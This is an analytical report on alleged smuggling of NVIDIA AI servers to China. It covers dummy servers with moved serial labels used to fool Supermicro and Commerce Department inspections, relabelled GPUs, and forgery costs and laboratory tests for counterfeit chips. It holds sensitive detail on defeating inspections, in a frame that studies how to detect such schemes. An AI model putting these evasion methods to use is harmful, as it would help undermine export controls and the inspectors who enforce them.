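According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro as if for the company's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, from where they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

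The figure in most headlines, about $2.5 billion, is the value of all the servers Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department's release gives a figure for the diversion itself only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, lists NVIDIA's H100, H200 and B200 among the processors. All of them needed an export licence for China, and neither Supermicro nor the defendants had one.

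*Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) quotes messages from the indictment that may explain the rush that spring. New export restrictions were due to start on May 13, 2025, and in January Liaw wrote to a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" In March the executive sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling NVIDIA chips to China and said it was very worrying. Liaw tried to reassure the executive, then kept asking about orders.

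### Two audits by the manufacturer

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious. Company-1 was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in the 2024 financial year, with $99.7 million in purchases, and its orders kept growing, a warning sign that moving labels could not hide. The staff put some shipments on hold and started an audit in late 2024.

Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor employed by Supermicro to do the inspection, and helped produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space for all its servers.

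Supermicro planned a stricter audit for August 2025, and this time the group allegedly used dummy servers. The Justice Department says there were thousands of them, while Gerut says there were hundreds. The department's release describes them as "non-working, physical replicas" of Supermicro's servers. They stood in the warehouses where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones. Sun wrote that the job would take about 100 people, as well as forklift drivers, meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse.

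The audit may not have required all this work. The indictment, as quoted by the Californian television station KEYT, alleges that one of the auditors was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1, and that Sun gave this auditor photographs and videos of the staged servers. An auditor who works from someone else's photographs can't choose which box to open or look behind the front row. It is unclear whether a colleague walked through the warehouses instead. Even a careful colleague who only counted boxes and read labels would have found that they matched the list.

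Reports of the case often mention an inspection of 2,107 servers. Gerut traces the number to a text message in the indictment. Sun told Liaw in it that the August audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* attributes the count to Supermicro's compliance team. Both versions could be true if Sun was passing on the auditors' total. In either version, the figure comes from the Supermicro case and from the company's own audit, not from the US government inspection that followed in December.

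### The hair dryer and the Commerce Department

In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker taking dummies out of their boxes. They used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, then put the dummies back in Supermicro's boxes. EconoTimes dates the recording to December 18, the day before the inspection.

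Heat softens the glue on a sticker, so it peels off in one piece and can be stuck to another surface. Sun and the broker allegedly relabelled both the boxes and the dummies inside. If they did so consistently, an officer who opened a box and compared its number with the one on the dummy would have found a match. The Justice Department's release does not specify whether the stickers were taken from the real servers or newly printed.

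Some of the dummies had already been displayed in August. They may have been relabelled because the officer was coming with a different list of serial numbers, so the same metal case had to pass as a different server. If so, close-up photographs from both visits might have shown the same scratches under two different numbers. Supermicro and the Commerce Department would have had to share their pictures to compare them.

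During the visit, Sun allegedly called himself "Michael", claimed to work for Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions. The officer never saw the real servers, which were already in China, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. It is unproven whether the dummies fooled the officer, because the Justice Department calls the visit an attempt to pass the inspection and its release omits what the officer concluded.

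The published allegations refer to boxes, labels and counts, but not to anyone switching on a server. Keeping the servers in a warehouse gave Company-1 an excuse for not running them, since boxed servers have no power or cooling. But a warehouse was an odd place to keep such expensive equipment for long, because AI servers earn no money in storage and lose value as newer models come out.

The group also needed time to prepare. About 100 people can't arrange hundreds of replicas in an hour, and the relabelling took place the day before the officer came. A visit at short notice would have made both jobs harder, although the dummies from August were still available in December.

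### How the scheme came to light

The charges show how prosecutors expect to prove the scheme but not how they discovered it. The public evidence is mainly encrypted messages about orders, destinations and ways to deceive the auditors, along with the camera footage and photographs of the dummies, and none of it depends on an inspector having recognised a replica.

Prosecutors filed the indictment on March 17, 2026, three months after the Commerce Department's visit. That is quick for a case with messages going back to 2024, so the investigation may have started before the visit. The visit may have been part of it. The Justice Department thanked the FBI and the Commerce Department's export enforcement bureau, but did not mention a tip from Supermicro or from anyone at the warehouse.

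The footage is still a useful clue for inspectors. They can easily recognise a person moving stickers on video, even though a moved sticker looks the same, at least from a normal distance, as one that has always been there. The cameras helped because they were recording before the inspection began.

### What Sun has admitted

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on October 8, 2026, under a deal with prosecutors, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The plea covers four counts, one more than the March indictment. They include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

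Sun has therefore admitted helping to divert the servers. The count most closely related to the staged inspection is conspiracy to defraud the United States, but Sun, like the Cisco counterfeiter Aksoy, did not necessarily admit every act in the indictment. The use of the hair dryer is best described as an allegation with video evidence.

The deal requires Sun to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, so a trial of Liaw could reveal more about the dummy servers. EconoTimes dates the agreement to November 12, five weeks after the plea that Constantin reported. As of December 1, Sun was in home detention in New York, with sentencing set for September 8, 2027. Liaw had pleaded not guilty and was due in court on May 3, 2027. Prosecutors said Chang was living in Taiwan and still at large.

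Supermicro is not a defendant, and says the accused deceived it. In August 2026 Gerut (2026) reported that an investigation led by the company's board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. That finding covers only current managers, and Liaw was a senior vice-president until the charges. There is no sign yet of a court ruling on the dummy servers. EconoTimes mentions a decision to exclude key evidence in one of five prosecutions over diverted NVIDIA equipment, but does not identify the case.

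### Real processors under an invented brand

In another American investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, the hardware was genuine and the labels were meant to hide it. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) sets out the evidence against Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia IT company whose parent is in Beijing. The document is a Commerce Department agent's affidavit, which only has to show probable cause, so its claims are allegations rather than findings.

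According to Fox, a logistics company in Hong Kong and its partners obtained NVIDIA processors through intermediaries, who claimed the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. One Houston company bought at least $60 million worth of H100s and H200s. The goods went to American warehouses, where workers replaced or covered NVIDIA's labels with those of a brand called SANDKYAN. Agents searched for a company of that name and found none.

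On May 12, 2025, an undercover agent spent an hour in a New Jersey warehouse with two people who were relabeling boxes. They had sheets of preprinted labels with new barcodes, and one of them said the change was for "export purposes". The next day, agents found other tape stuck over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes. New labels described the contents as "Adapter Group", made in Taiwan, and carried new product numbers, serial numbers and QR codes.

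The false names also appeared in the export papers. From March 12 until at least May 13, a New York shipping company filed declarations for "adapter" products that supposedly needed no licence. It left blank the field for the code that shows whether an item is controlled. Agents believe that a March shipment of 23 "Sandkyan Adapter Group" pieces to Hong Kong contained GPUs, which would mean the disguise worked at least once.

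The disguise was never meant to survive a close look, because an NVIDIA baseboard, a large circuit board that carries several processors, does not look like an adapter to anyone who knows the product. But even with the goods in their hands, the agents could not identify everything. Their list of detained items includes 23 NVIDIA baseboards of unknown part and model "due to label modifications". The agents could tell who had made these boards but not which model they were, which matters because export controls depend on the model.

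Tips exposed the scheme before anyone examined the hardware. On May 10, a representative of the logistics company that stored the goods told agents about the pallets and gave them photographs. The representative had seen the NVIDIA markings during an earlier inspection. Later that month, an employee of Yuan's company told agents about a separate shipment of 85 A100 processors at its Virginia office.

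A man from the Shenzhen company behind the shipment had asked this employee to remove NVIDIA's labels and attach new ones. Yuan allegedly vetoed the new labels because they could look suspicious. The employee removed the originals and gave them to the agents. By June 3 the processors were in a New Jersey warehouse, labeled "Contactor controllers". On June 10 agents opened all 26 boxes and found the 85 A100s.

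The invented brand also helped connect the two shipments. During the investigation, a parcel of hundreds of SANDKYAN labels arrived at Yuan's company from Hong Kong. The labels were identical to those in the New Jersey warehouse.

### An inspection by the smugglers

After agents took the first batch to a government-controlled warehouse, the smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen it. They offered $1 million for its return but insisted on inspecting the goods before paying. Yuan allegedly helped arrange six inspectors, who came on May 27 while undercover agents watched.

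The six opened every box, checked that it held the disguised goods and counted its contents. They had an inventory of 91 H200 baseboards, 43 A100 modules, 14 cards, two whole servers and 29 motherboards, along with photographs of NVIDIA's labels and of boards with SANDKYAN labels.

The smugglers seem to have been more careful with their own purchase than Supermicro's auditor was with Company-1's. They stood to lose $1 million if a box was empty. They also had to keep a guide matching the false labels to the real products, because their own inspectors might not have recognised the goods without it. Such a guide is useful to investigators, and Fox cites it in the affidavit.

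Relabelling a GPU as an adapter is not a substitution attack, because nothing takes the GPU's place, but an operator could use the two methods together. To remove a registered server, the operator would have to get it out unnoticed and leave something behind for the inspector. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege both steps, saying that the real servers went into unmarked boxes and that labels were moved onto dummies. The table compares how the two disguises would fare in the same checks.

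| Check | Dummy with a real server's identity | Real GPU with an invented identity |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the label | Matches the list | Names a product that needs no licence |
| Looking up the serial number with the manufacturer | Passes, if the number belongs to a real server of that model | Fails, if the checker knows whom to ask |
| Opening the box | Passes, if the replica is good | Exposes the GPU to someone who knows the product |
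| Switching the hardware on | Fails | Reveals the real model, unless someone has altered the firmware |

Customs officers and inspectors therefore need different checks. An officer at a port is looking for undeclared goods, and opening the box is usually enough to find them. An inspector at a registered site is checking whether any listed item is missing, and a convincing replica can fool the inspector even after the box is opened.

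### Taiwan's forged documents and staged audit

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, have alleged another staged check. On August 24, 2026, they indicted nine people over servers containing NVIDIA's B300, a newer processor than the B200. The group allegedly forged documents and faked a data-centre audit to get around US export controls. *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026) reports that the nine include a senior NVIDIA manager and two Supermicro employees. According to EconoTimes, 74 of the 130 servers reached China. Officials seized the other 56 at Taiwan's border.

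The published details do not include moved serial labels. The alleged audit is relevant because it would have given the sellers a record of a check that was not real, much like the edited laboratory reports of Vasquez, who traded in re-marked chips.

Breaking US export controls is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, so the prosecutors brought charges that included breach of trust. A country that hosts inspections may therefore need its own law against deceiving the inspectors. Otherwise, prosecutors have to find another offence that fits, such as cheating an employer.

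Mills values the 56 seized servers at more than $15 million, or about $270,000 each. At that price, the 2,107 units in Supermicro's August audit would have been worth about $565 million, less than a quarter of what Company-1 bought. The comparison is rough, because the server models differ and a declared value can be too low, but it suggests that even an honest count in August would have left most of the purchases unchecked.

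### Changes since the charges

The clearest government response came on November 16, 2026, when the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. This gives officials a chance to question a buyer like Company-1 before the servers leave, but it does not change what an officer does in a warehouse afterwards.

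NVIDIA has reportedly tightened its checks on AI servers. Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, connects the change to the investigations in the United States and Taiwan. Whether the checks would catch a dummy depends on whether someone independent of the seller runs the server, since an NVIDIA manager and Supermicro staff are among the accused in Taiwan.

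US authorities were already hiding trackers in shipments of AI servers, including Supermicro's, to build cases against suspected smugglers, according to a Reuters report that SiliconANGLE (2025) summarised in August 2025. A tracker does not rely on labels, so it can reveal a diversion that the paperwork conceals, provided it stays with the hardware.

The trackers were often in the packaging, however, and Company-1's servers were allegedly moved to different boxes before they went to China. A tracker in a discarded box would have stayed at the warehouse. If the group had then used that box for a dummy, the tracker's signal would have supported the false story that the server was still there.

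## What it costs to forge a marking or serial number

Forgers seldom publish their costs, so most public figures are prices paid for finished fakes. A selling price is an upper bound on the forger's cost, provided the forger did not sell at a loss. The price also covers the old chip or board underneath, transport and every seller's profit, so it isn't an estimate of the forger's cost.

### From a hair dryer to a redesigned board

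Moving a label is the cheapest forgery. In the dummy-server case, Sun and another broker alledgedly did it with a hair dryer, and nothing in the U.S. Department of Justice's account suggests they needed special training. The Department doesn't say how many stickers they moved or how long it took. If each person moved ten an hour and earned $20 an hour, the labour would cost $2 a sticker.

The object that receives the label can cost more than the label. Mujtaba reported in *Chinese Factories Dismantling Thousands of NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 “Gaming” GPUs* that resellers in China often sold the boards and coolers left over from these gaming cards for less than $50. The complete cards had cost $1,600 or more, so the shell of a genuine card cost about 3% of the original price. This is a scrap price and doesn't include any forging.

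Printing a new label takes a printer and a design to copy. The smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly used preprinted sheets. According to *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the network smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Even at several dollars a label, the printing cost would have been negligible by comparison.

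Those labels only had to hide what the goods were. A label that passes goods off as a specific real product needs a serial number that the manufacturer has on record for that model, and preferably one that no other customer will look up. Aksoy's staff allegedly spent their time screening numbers against Cisco's records, so finding a safe number may have cost more than printing it.

Re-marking a chip takes more equipment and practice. Sharpe (2011), in *Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the U.S. Military Supply Chain*, described a "huge infrastructure" of businesses around Shantou that harvested and processed used chips, so a trader didn't need a workshop. The published accounts of the military cases give only the price of the finished chip, not of the re-marking or a laser marker.

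The lowest such price is one Sharpe heard about in Shenzhen in 2008, where local buyers paid 30% of the authentic price for chips they knew were counterfeit. Because 15% of the chips might not work, each working chip cost as much as 35% of the authentic price. If the authentic chip sold for $10, the counterfeit's $3 price had to cover the used chip, the re-marking and the dealer's profit.

The price in the Vasquez case is better documented and much higher. Heinichen reports in *Rogelio Vasquez Sentenced to 46 Months' Incarceration* that undercover agents paid $91,580 for 82 chips marked as Xilinx and 24 marked as Analog Devices, an average of about $864 per chip. The two types may have had very different prices. The average also reflects what Vasquez charged, not what the Chinese supplier charged him. The agents apparently posed as buyers who knew about the forgery, because Vasquez promised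 them that the supplier would "do a perfect job of re-marking the parts".

The same sale shows that a custom marking costs little extra, since the workshop had to print some date code anyway. The agents asked for one that, according to Xilinx, did not exist, and Vasquez told the supplier to print it. Getting a code right requires research, which neither Vasquez nor the supplier seems to have done.

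A false die takes more work, since someone has to mount it on a board and make the surroundings look right. The best upper bound on the cost is the $222 a Chinese repairer paid in June 2026 for a "broken" RTX 4090 with a plastic die. Unless the seller lost money, the board, fake die, scrap memory and labour together cost less than that. The $1,390 another buyer paid for each re-engraved card is a much weaker bound, because that buyer expected a real RTX 4090.

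The most expensive forgeries are devices rebuilt to pass an electronic check. The IPR Center says that Aksoy wired at least $55 million to suppliers in Hong Kong and China for products that would have listed for over $1 billion if genuine. The suppliers therefore received about 5.5% of list price, and their own costs were presumably lower. Large customers rarely pay list price for network equipment, so the payments were a larger share of ordinary prices.

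Dividing the $55 million in payments by the about 61,310 devices that Aksoy's Amazon shops sold gives a rough estimate of $900 per device. The true average was probably lower, because the business also sold through other channels, though the total payments may have been higher than $55 million. The price covered both the old device and the work of disguising it.

An average cost per forgery doesn't show the one-time cost of working out how to beat the check. The forgers had redesigned the whole board for one of the two switches that F-Secure examined. If the design had cost $1 million, it would have added $100 to each of 10,000 switches, but $20,000 to each of 50. An operator who wanted to replace a few dozen AI processors would have to spread such a cost over only those few dozen. There is no public case of anyone forging the private key in an H100, so there is no public price for it.

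| Forgery | Best public figure | What the figure measures | Equipment and skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a label | None; under $50 for a stripped gaming board that still has one | Scrap price of the board or cooler | Hair dryer, little skill |
| Printing a label | None | – | Printer, a design to copy and a plausible serial number |
| Re-marking a package | 30% of the authentic price in 2008; $864 a chip in 2015–16 | Selling price of the finished chip | Sanding and coating materials, printer or laser, practised workers |
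| Fitting a false die | $222 in 2026 | Selling price of a whole card described as broken | Soldering equipment, knowledge of the real layout |
| Rebuilding a device to pass an electronic check | Roughly $900 a device or less | Suppliers' selling price, including their profit | Electronics and software engineers |

The examples are ordered by the work involved because their prices are for very different goods. A re-marked military chip is no harder to make than a graphics card with a plastic die, but the chip sold for $864 and the card for $222 because the chip's buyer expected to resell it as a genuine part.

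### When a substitution pays

A forger who cares only about money will substitute an item if

V > C + pP

where V is the value gained, C is the cost of the fake, p is the chance of detection and P is the penalty. All the amounts are per item, so a penalty for a whole scheme has to be divided by the number of fakes. Anything the authorities take back counts as part of P. Rearranging the condition gives the chance of detection at which the forger breaks even, (V − C)/P.

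The chance of detection is the hardest number to find. To estimate how many AI chips smugglers have taken to China, the research group Epoch AI assumed in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that a median of 25% of diverted computing power had been discovered, with a range of 10–80%. This is an informed guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It also includes discoveries by journalists and investigators long after the event, so the chance that one inspector recognises one dummy could be much lower.

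The chance may also be rising. Constantin mentions that prosecutors charged a California man around the start of October 2026 with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. The examples below all use 25%, although Epoch AI chose that figure for smuggled AI chips, not counterfeit military parts.

#### A re-marked chip

The value gained is the selling price, $864, but the cost of the fake is unknown. If a genuine chip would have sold for about the same amount, and Vasquez paid the Shenzhen price of 30% of the genuine price, the fake cost about $259.

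For the penalty, the example uses Vasquez's sentence of 46 months in prison and $144,000 in restitution. Any dollar value for prison time is arbitrary. At a deliberately high $1 million a year, the total penalty is about $3.98 million, or $442 for each of the 9,000 chips Vasquez admitted to trafficking. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty is about $110 per chip.

The costs then total $369 a chip, of which the fake is the larger part at $259, and the forger makes $495. The trade would have been profitable even if arrest had been certain, since that would have cost the forger $442 a chip, and $259 plus $442 is still less than the $864 the forger receives.

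This result depends on the high price, and Vasquez probably sold many of the 9,000 chips for far less. At lower prices, the cost of the fake falls but the penalty per chip stays the same. On these assumptions, re-marking is profitable only for chips that sell for more than about $158. If the forger values avoiding a year in prison at $120,000 instead of $1 million, the threshold drops to about $24.

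The calculation also leaves out the 169,148 counterfeits that Vasquez forfeited, because nobody has published what they cost. If they cost $5 each, they would add about $94 to the penalty for each chip sold. Selling the $864 chips would still be profitable, though only barely if arrest were certain.

#### A dummy AI server

Here the smuggler gains the difference between the price in China and the price elsewhere. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* says that in the months before July 2025, just before the August audit, a unit ready to plug into a data centre sold for about $489,000. That was about 50% more than similar products cost in the United States, which implies an American price of about $326,000 and a gain of about $163,000 per unit.

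Notebookcheck gives the Chinese price of a unit with eight B200 processors as 3–3.5 million yuan, and $489,000 matches the top of that range. At the bottom of the range, the gain would be about $140,000. In Epoch AI's table of smuggling cases, one dealer's roughly 2,000 chips were worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price and $103 million on resale, a gain of about $212,000 for every eight chips. Another dealer's 4,800 chips went from $180 million to $230 million, a gain of about $83,000 for every eight. All these gains are before the costs of shipping, middlemen and any bribes.

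No public source gives the cost of a dummy server. The example uses an assumed cost of $5,000, which covers a metal case made to look real, a box, labels and a share of the warehouse labour.

The penalty consists of prison time and confiscation. The three defendants in the Supermicro case originally faced a maximum of 30 years each. If a year in prison is valued at $1 million, that comes to $90 million, or about $43,000 for each of the 2,107 units in the August audit. This figure is high because judges rarely impose the maximum. The example also assumes that a court would confiscate an amount equal to the server's American price. The total penalty is then about $369,000, and the expected penalty is about $92,000.

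| Per item | Re-marked chip | Dummy AI server |
|---|---|---|
| Value gained | $864 | $163,000 |
| Cost of the fake (assumed) | $259 | $5,000 |
| Penalty if detected (partly assumed) | $442 | $369,000 |
| Expected penalty at a 25% chance | $110 | $92,000 |
| Expected profit | $495 | $66,000 |

For the server, the expected penalty is about 18 times the cost of the dummy. The scheme breaks even at a 43% chance of detection, which is well within Epoch AI's range. If the dummy cost twice as much, the break-even chance would fall only to 41%. Making labels harder to forge would therefore do little to deter the scheme unless it also made detection more likely. Requiring the server to be run could deter it more, because the smuggler might then have to substitute another working server, which costs more than the smuggler gains.

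Confiscation matters more than prison in this example. Without confiscation, the penalty is only $43,000 a server, and the scheme is profitable even if detection is certain. The real servers had allegedly left for China before anyone inspected the dummies, so a court could take money from the defendants but probably not the hardware.

### Tighter controls make a fake more valuable

The 2025 prices are out of date. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Financial Times investigation, reported in June 2026 that the black-market price of NVIDIA's DGX B300 server had more than doubled in six months, from 4 million yuan. *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, put the price at over 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million, compared with $400,000 in the United States.

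At those prices the gain is about $700,000 a server. The dummy, the confiscated purchase price and the prison terms together come to about $448,000, so the scheme would make money even if the smuggler were certain to be caught. The penalties that might have deterred a smuggler in July 2025 were no longer large enough.

Asking prices had risen again by November. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported offers of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. That implies an American price of about $570,000 to $680,000, well above the $400,000 reported in June, so the offers may be for better-equipped servers. Buyers also may not have paid the asking prices. Still, the gain could be several times what it was when the dummies went into the warehouses.

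凤凰网 attributes the increase to the American crackdown on shipments through third countries. Enforcement therefore raises the chance of detection but also makes each server that gets through more valuable. Penalties that don't rise with the black-market price deter less as controls tighten.

A government that hides servers from an international registry would fit the condition less well. It might want to use the computing power itself, in which case V would have no market price. P would be whatever the other parties to the agreement did in response, and government officials need not expect prison. The fraud cases help estimate only C, which was the smallest term in the server example.

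### What the fake does not include

The materials for forging are cheap. Assuming $5,000 each, 2,107 dummy servers would cost about $10.5 million, around 2% of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025. But the dummies were useful only to a group that had already obtained the real servers. Obtaining them took a front company, false leases, a "friendly" auditor, rented warehouses and people inside Supermicro who got the company to lift its holds on shipments.

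Company-1 also needed access to a lot of money. Epoch AI estimates that its $2.5 billion of purchases contained about 80,000 chips, which works out to $250,000 per eight-chip server. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a similar price in another case, where a December 2023 purchase order was for 232 servers at $61,788,560, or about $266,330 each. Borrowing $250,000 for three months at 10% a year would cost $6,250, more than the assumed cost of a dummy.

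In that second case, the front was not convincing. The three defendants allegedly tried to send the servers to China through a company in Thailand. In January 2024 the manufacturer, probably Supermicro, noticed that the supposed buyer was not included in the emails about its own order. Employees of the chipmaker, probably NVIDIA, were also suspicious. The manufacturer put the order on hold and refunded the deposit. NVIDIA told CRN that the group never received any of its processors. The scheme failed before the group had anything to relabel, so a cheaper or better dummy would have made no difference.

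Large orders create further difficulties because they attract attention. Epoch AI cites a broker known as William, whose $120 million order was big enough to require an inspection by NVIDIA staff at the customer's site. A smaller operation can avoid much of this. The same table of cases includes a college student with six chips, who presumably didn't need a warehouse or a cooperative auditor.

The expected profit from the Supermicro scheme could have covered the cost of organising it. In the worked example, the group expects to make $66,000 on each of 2,107 servers, so it could spend about $139 million on insiders, rent, brokers and the front company before losing money. The actual spending on these is not public. A state that runs its own data centres would spend less because it already has the buildings and staff, and it needs no front company to buy hardware it already owns.

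Organisation also raises the chance of detection, because every extra participant can talk. An anonymous email with screenshots of the defendants' messages alerted the Commerce Department to the Thai scheme in early 2024, and Operation Gatekeeper also relied on tips. This risk remains even when the tools, such as a hair dryer, cost almost nothing.

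## Laboratory inspection: what each test caught

How often checks expose a cheap fake largely determines whether it is profitable. For re-marked chips, the best public evidence comes from GAO's undercover investigation for the Senate committee between August 2011 and February 2012. GAO published the result of each laboratory test on each purchase, including the tests that the fakes passed.

### Orders from a company that did not exist

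GAO invented a company with an owner, employees, a postal address, a website and an entry in the government's register of contractors. The company applied to three internet platforms where vendors sell hard-to-find military parts. One accepted it without all the required documents, and another accepted it after receiving the documents and some invented business references. The third turned it down. None of the platforms contacted the references.

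The company asked for new parts in their original packaging and received replies from 396 vendors, 334 of them in China. GAO chose the first of the lowest-priced vendors to provide enough information for an order, and all 16 purchases came from China. The purchases involved 13 named vendors, two of which may have been the same business because they gave the same contact person for payment.

Seven of the orders were for genuine part numbers that were obsolete or rare. Another five were for genuine part numbers with date codes later than the end of production, so no honest vendor could have filled them. The last four were for part numbers that had never existed, which the committee made by altering the characters that specify a real part's performance.

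Forty vendors offered to supply the non-existent parts, and the four that GAO paid all delivered something. GAO did not send these parts to a laboratory because the military's parts catalogue and the manufacturers had already confirmed that the numbers were invalid. Checking the numbers was the cheapest test in the investigation, but it works only against a seller who doesn't use a real part number.

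SMT Corp., whose vice-president, Sharpe, had described the Shantou workshops to the Senate, inspected the other 12 purchases and judged them all to be suspect counterfeits. They were four types of part: an amplifier, a voltage regulator, a memory chip and a multiplexer, which lets equipment check several signals in one place.

### Nine tests on twelve purchases

The table counts a purchase as failed if GAO recorded a failure for the chips that SMT examined from it.

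| Test | What it examines | Purchases tested | Purchases failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Surface, marking and metal legs | 12 | 12 |
| Electron microscopy | Fine traces of sanding or grinding | 12 | 10 |
| Decapsulation | The die | 12 | 9 |
| X-ray fluorescence | Chemical elements, mainly in the legs | 12 | 6 |
| Solvents | Permanence of the marking, and any false coating | 6 | 4 |
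| Dynasolve | Coatings that resist ordinary solvents | 4 | 3 |
| X-ray imaging | Internal structure of the closed package | 12 | 3 |
| Dimensions | Size and shape of the package | 12 | 1 |
| Solderability | Whether the legs take solder | 12 | 1 |
| All tests | | 94 | 49 |

The text of GAO's report gives a total of 93 tests because it counts seven for one memory-chip purchase, while the report's table shows eight. By either count, suspect parts passed almost half the tests. A buyer who ordered only X-ray images would have accepted nine of the 12 purchases.

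Visual inspection was the only test that every purchase failed. Inspectors usually look at every chip in a delivery, so they can compare the chips with each other. SMT found scuffs, bent legs, misshapen logos and tops that were a different colour from the undersides. Some amplifiers had tool marks on the underside, which suggested that someone had pulled the amplifiers off a circuit board. In one delivery of memory chips, some had faded markings and others were blank.

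These inspectors were specialists, and a warehouse clerk might miss signs that they caught. For instance, the voltage regulators had seals of different colours within the same lot. A clerk could easily take that for ordinary variation, but SMT recognised it as a common sign that someone had given chips from several lots the same marking.

Electron microscopy, usually done on two chips from each purchase, shows the same surface in much finer detail. It can reveal sandblasting and lapping, the precise grinding of a surface. Only two purchases passed, both voltage regulators.

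The solvent test uses an acetone rub to check for black topping and a milder mixture of mineral spirits and alcohol to check whether the marking is permanent. SMT did not use it on the amplifiers or voltage regulators. GAO explains that some re-marked parts have no coating to dissolve, while on others the solvents would remove even a genuine marking.

Two purchases of memory chips passed the solvent test, but one of them then failed with Dynasolve, a chemical that breaks down epoxy. That result is consistent with the acetone-proof coating that SMT had reported in 2009. On one purchase of multiplexers, Dynasolve uncovered the remains of another manufacturer's name and a different part number, one of the hardest results in the investigation to explain innocently.

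In X-ray fluorescence, an instrument aims X-rays at a part and identifies the chemical elements in it by the X-rays each one emits in response. Military specifications require at least 3% lead in the coating of the legs, but SMT found none on any of the amplifiers or voltage regulators. All the multiplexers and memory chips passed, but a counterfeit whose legs had been re-coated with the right solder would presumably have passed too. The voltage regulators' legs also had a different composition at the top than at the bottom, and SMT concluded that someone had lengthened them to deceive the buyer.

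X-ray imaging shows the die and the fine wires around it without opening the package. It exposed three purchases, each time because chips in the same delivery had different dies. Measuring the package exposed one purchase of memory chips. The solderability test, which mainly checks the quality of genuine parts, exposed one purchase of multiplexers.

Every purchase failed at least three tests, so no verdict depended on a single result. But the failures were not independent evidence, since visual inspection and electron microscopy often detected the same scratches.

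### What the die and the maker's records added

SMT used corrosive chemicals or a cutting tool to open packages from all 12 purchases. Nine purchases failed, but only two of them contained dies that clearly belonged to a different part. In one, packages marked as one company's memory chip contained a competitor's dies, with a different part number. One die had a copyright date of 1986 and another had a date of 1992. In the other, a purchase of multiplexers, SMT found two types of die, one of which was wrong for the part number.

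Six of the nine failures were purchases of amplifiers and voltage regulators whose dies carried inconsistent markings. The dies may have been the right type, but chips sold as one lot contained dies from different production runs. The manufacturer of the voltage regulators told SMT that this was "very unusual" and suspicious. The ninth failure was the purchase of multiplexers on which Dynasolve had uncovered another company's name. Their dies had too few markings to identify them, so the solvent provided better evidence than opening the package.

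The three purchases that passed decapsulation were all memory chips, probably real ones that someone had re-marked to look newer. A used or backdated die looks the same as any other of its design. In these cases the evidence was on the outside of the package or in the manufacturer's records.

Comparing chips from the same lot therefore revealed most of the failures inside the package. This method would help less with a single AI processor, because there is no lot to compare it with. It can also miss counterfeits if the forger starts with a uniform batch. ERAI's *How to Spot a Counterfeit* describes chips sold as Analog Devices parts, five of which looked consistent under X-ray. When the laboratory opened one, the die had an unknown logo and did not match the die of a known good chip. Only a genuine sample or the manufacturer can show that a uniform lot is counterfeit.

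Manufacturers' records showed that several date codes were false. The maker of the memory chip had last shipped it in 2003, but two purchases had date codes from 2006 and 2007. The voltage regulator reached "last time buy" status, when a manufacturer takes final orders, in September 2001, but one purchase was marked 2008. Manufacturers can still deliver for a while after taking final orders, so a 2002 code would have been much weaker evidence.

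GAO asked for impossible dates in these five date-code orders to test the vendors. The results show that vendors would supply a false date on request, but not how often they would choose an impossible one themselves. In two of the ordinary orders, one for amplifiers and one for voltage regulators, the forgers also chose codes that the manufacturers said did not fit their marking schemes.

### Laboratories on blind trial

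GAO warned that its purchases could not show how common counterfeits are. The committee had picked the part numbers, and buying from the lowest bidders probably increased the share of fakes.

SMT received no genuine chips for comparison, which is a more serious gap for judging the tests. A laboratory that called every part suspect would also have scored 12 out of 12. The investigation therefore gives no false-alarm rate, the share of genuine parts that a test wrongly flags as suspect. Measuring that rate requires a blind trial, in which laboratories receive genuine and counterfeit parts without knowing which are which.

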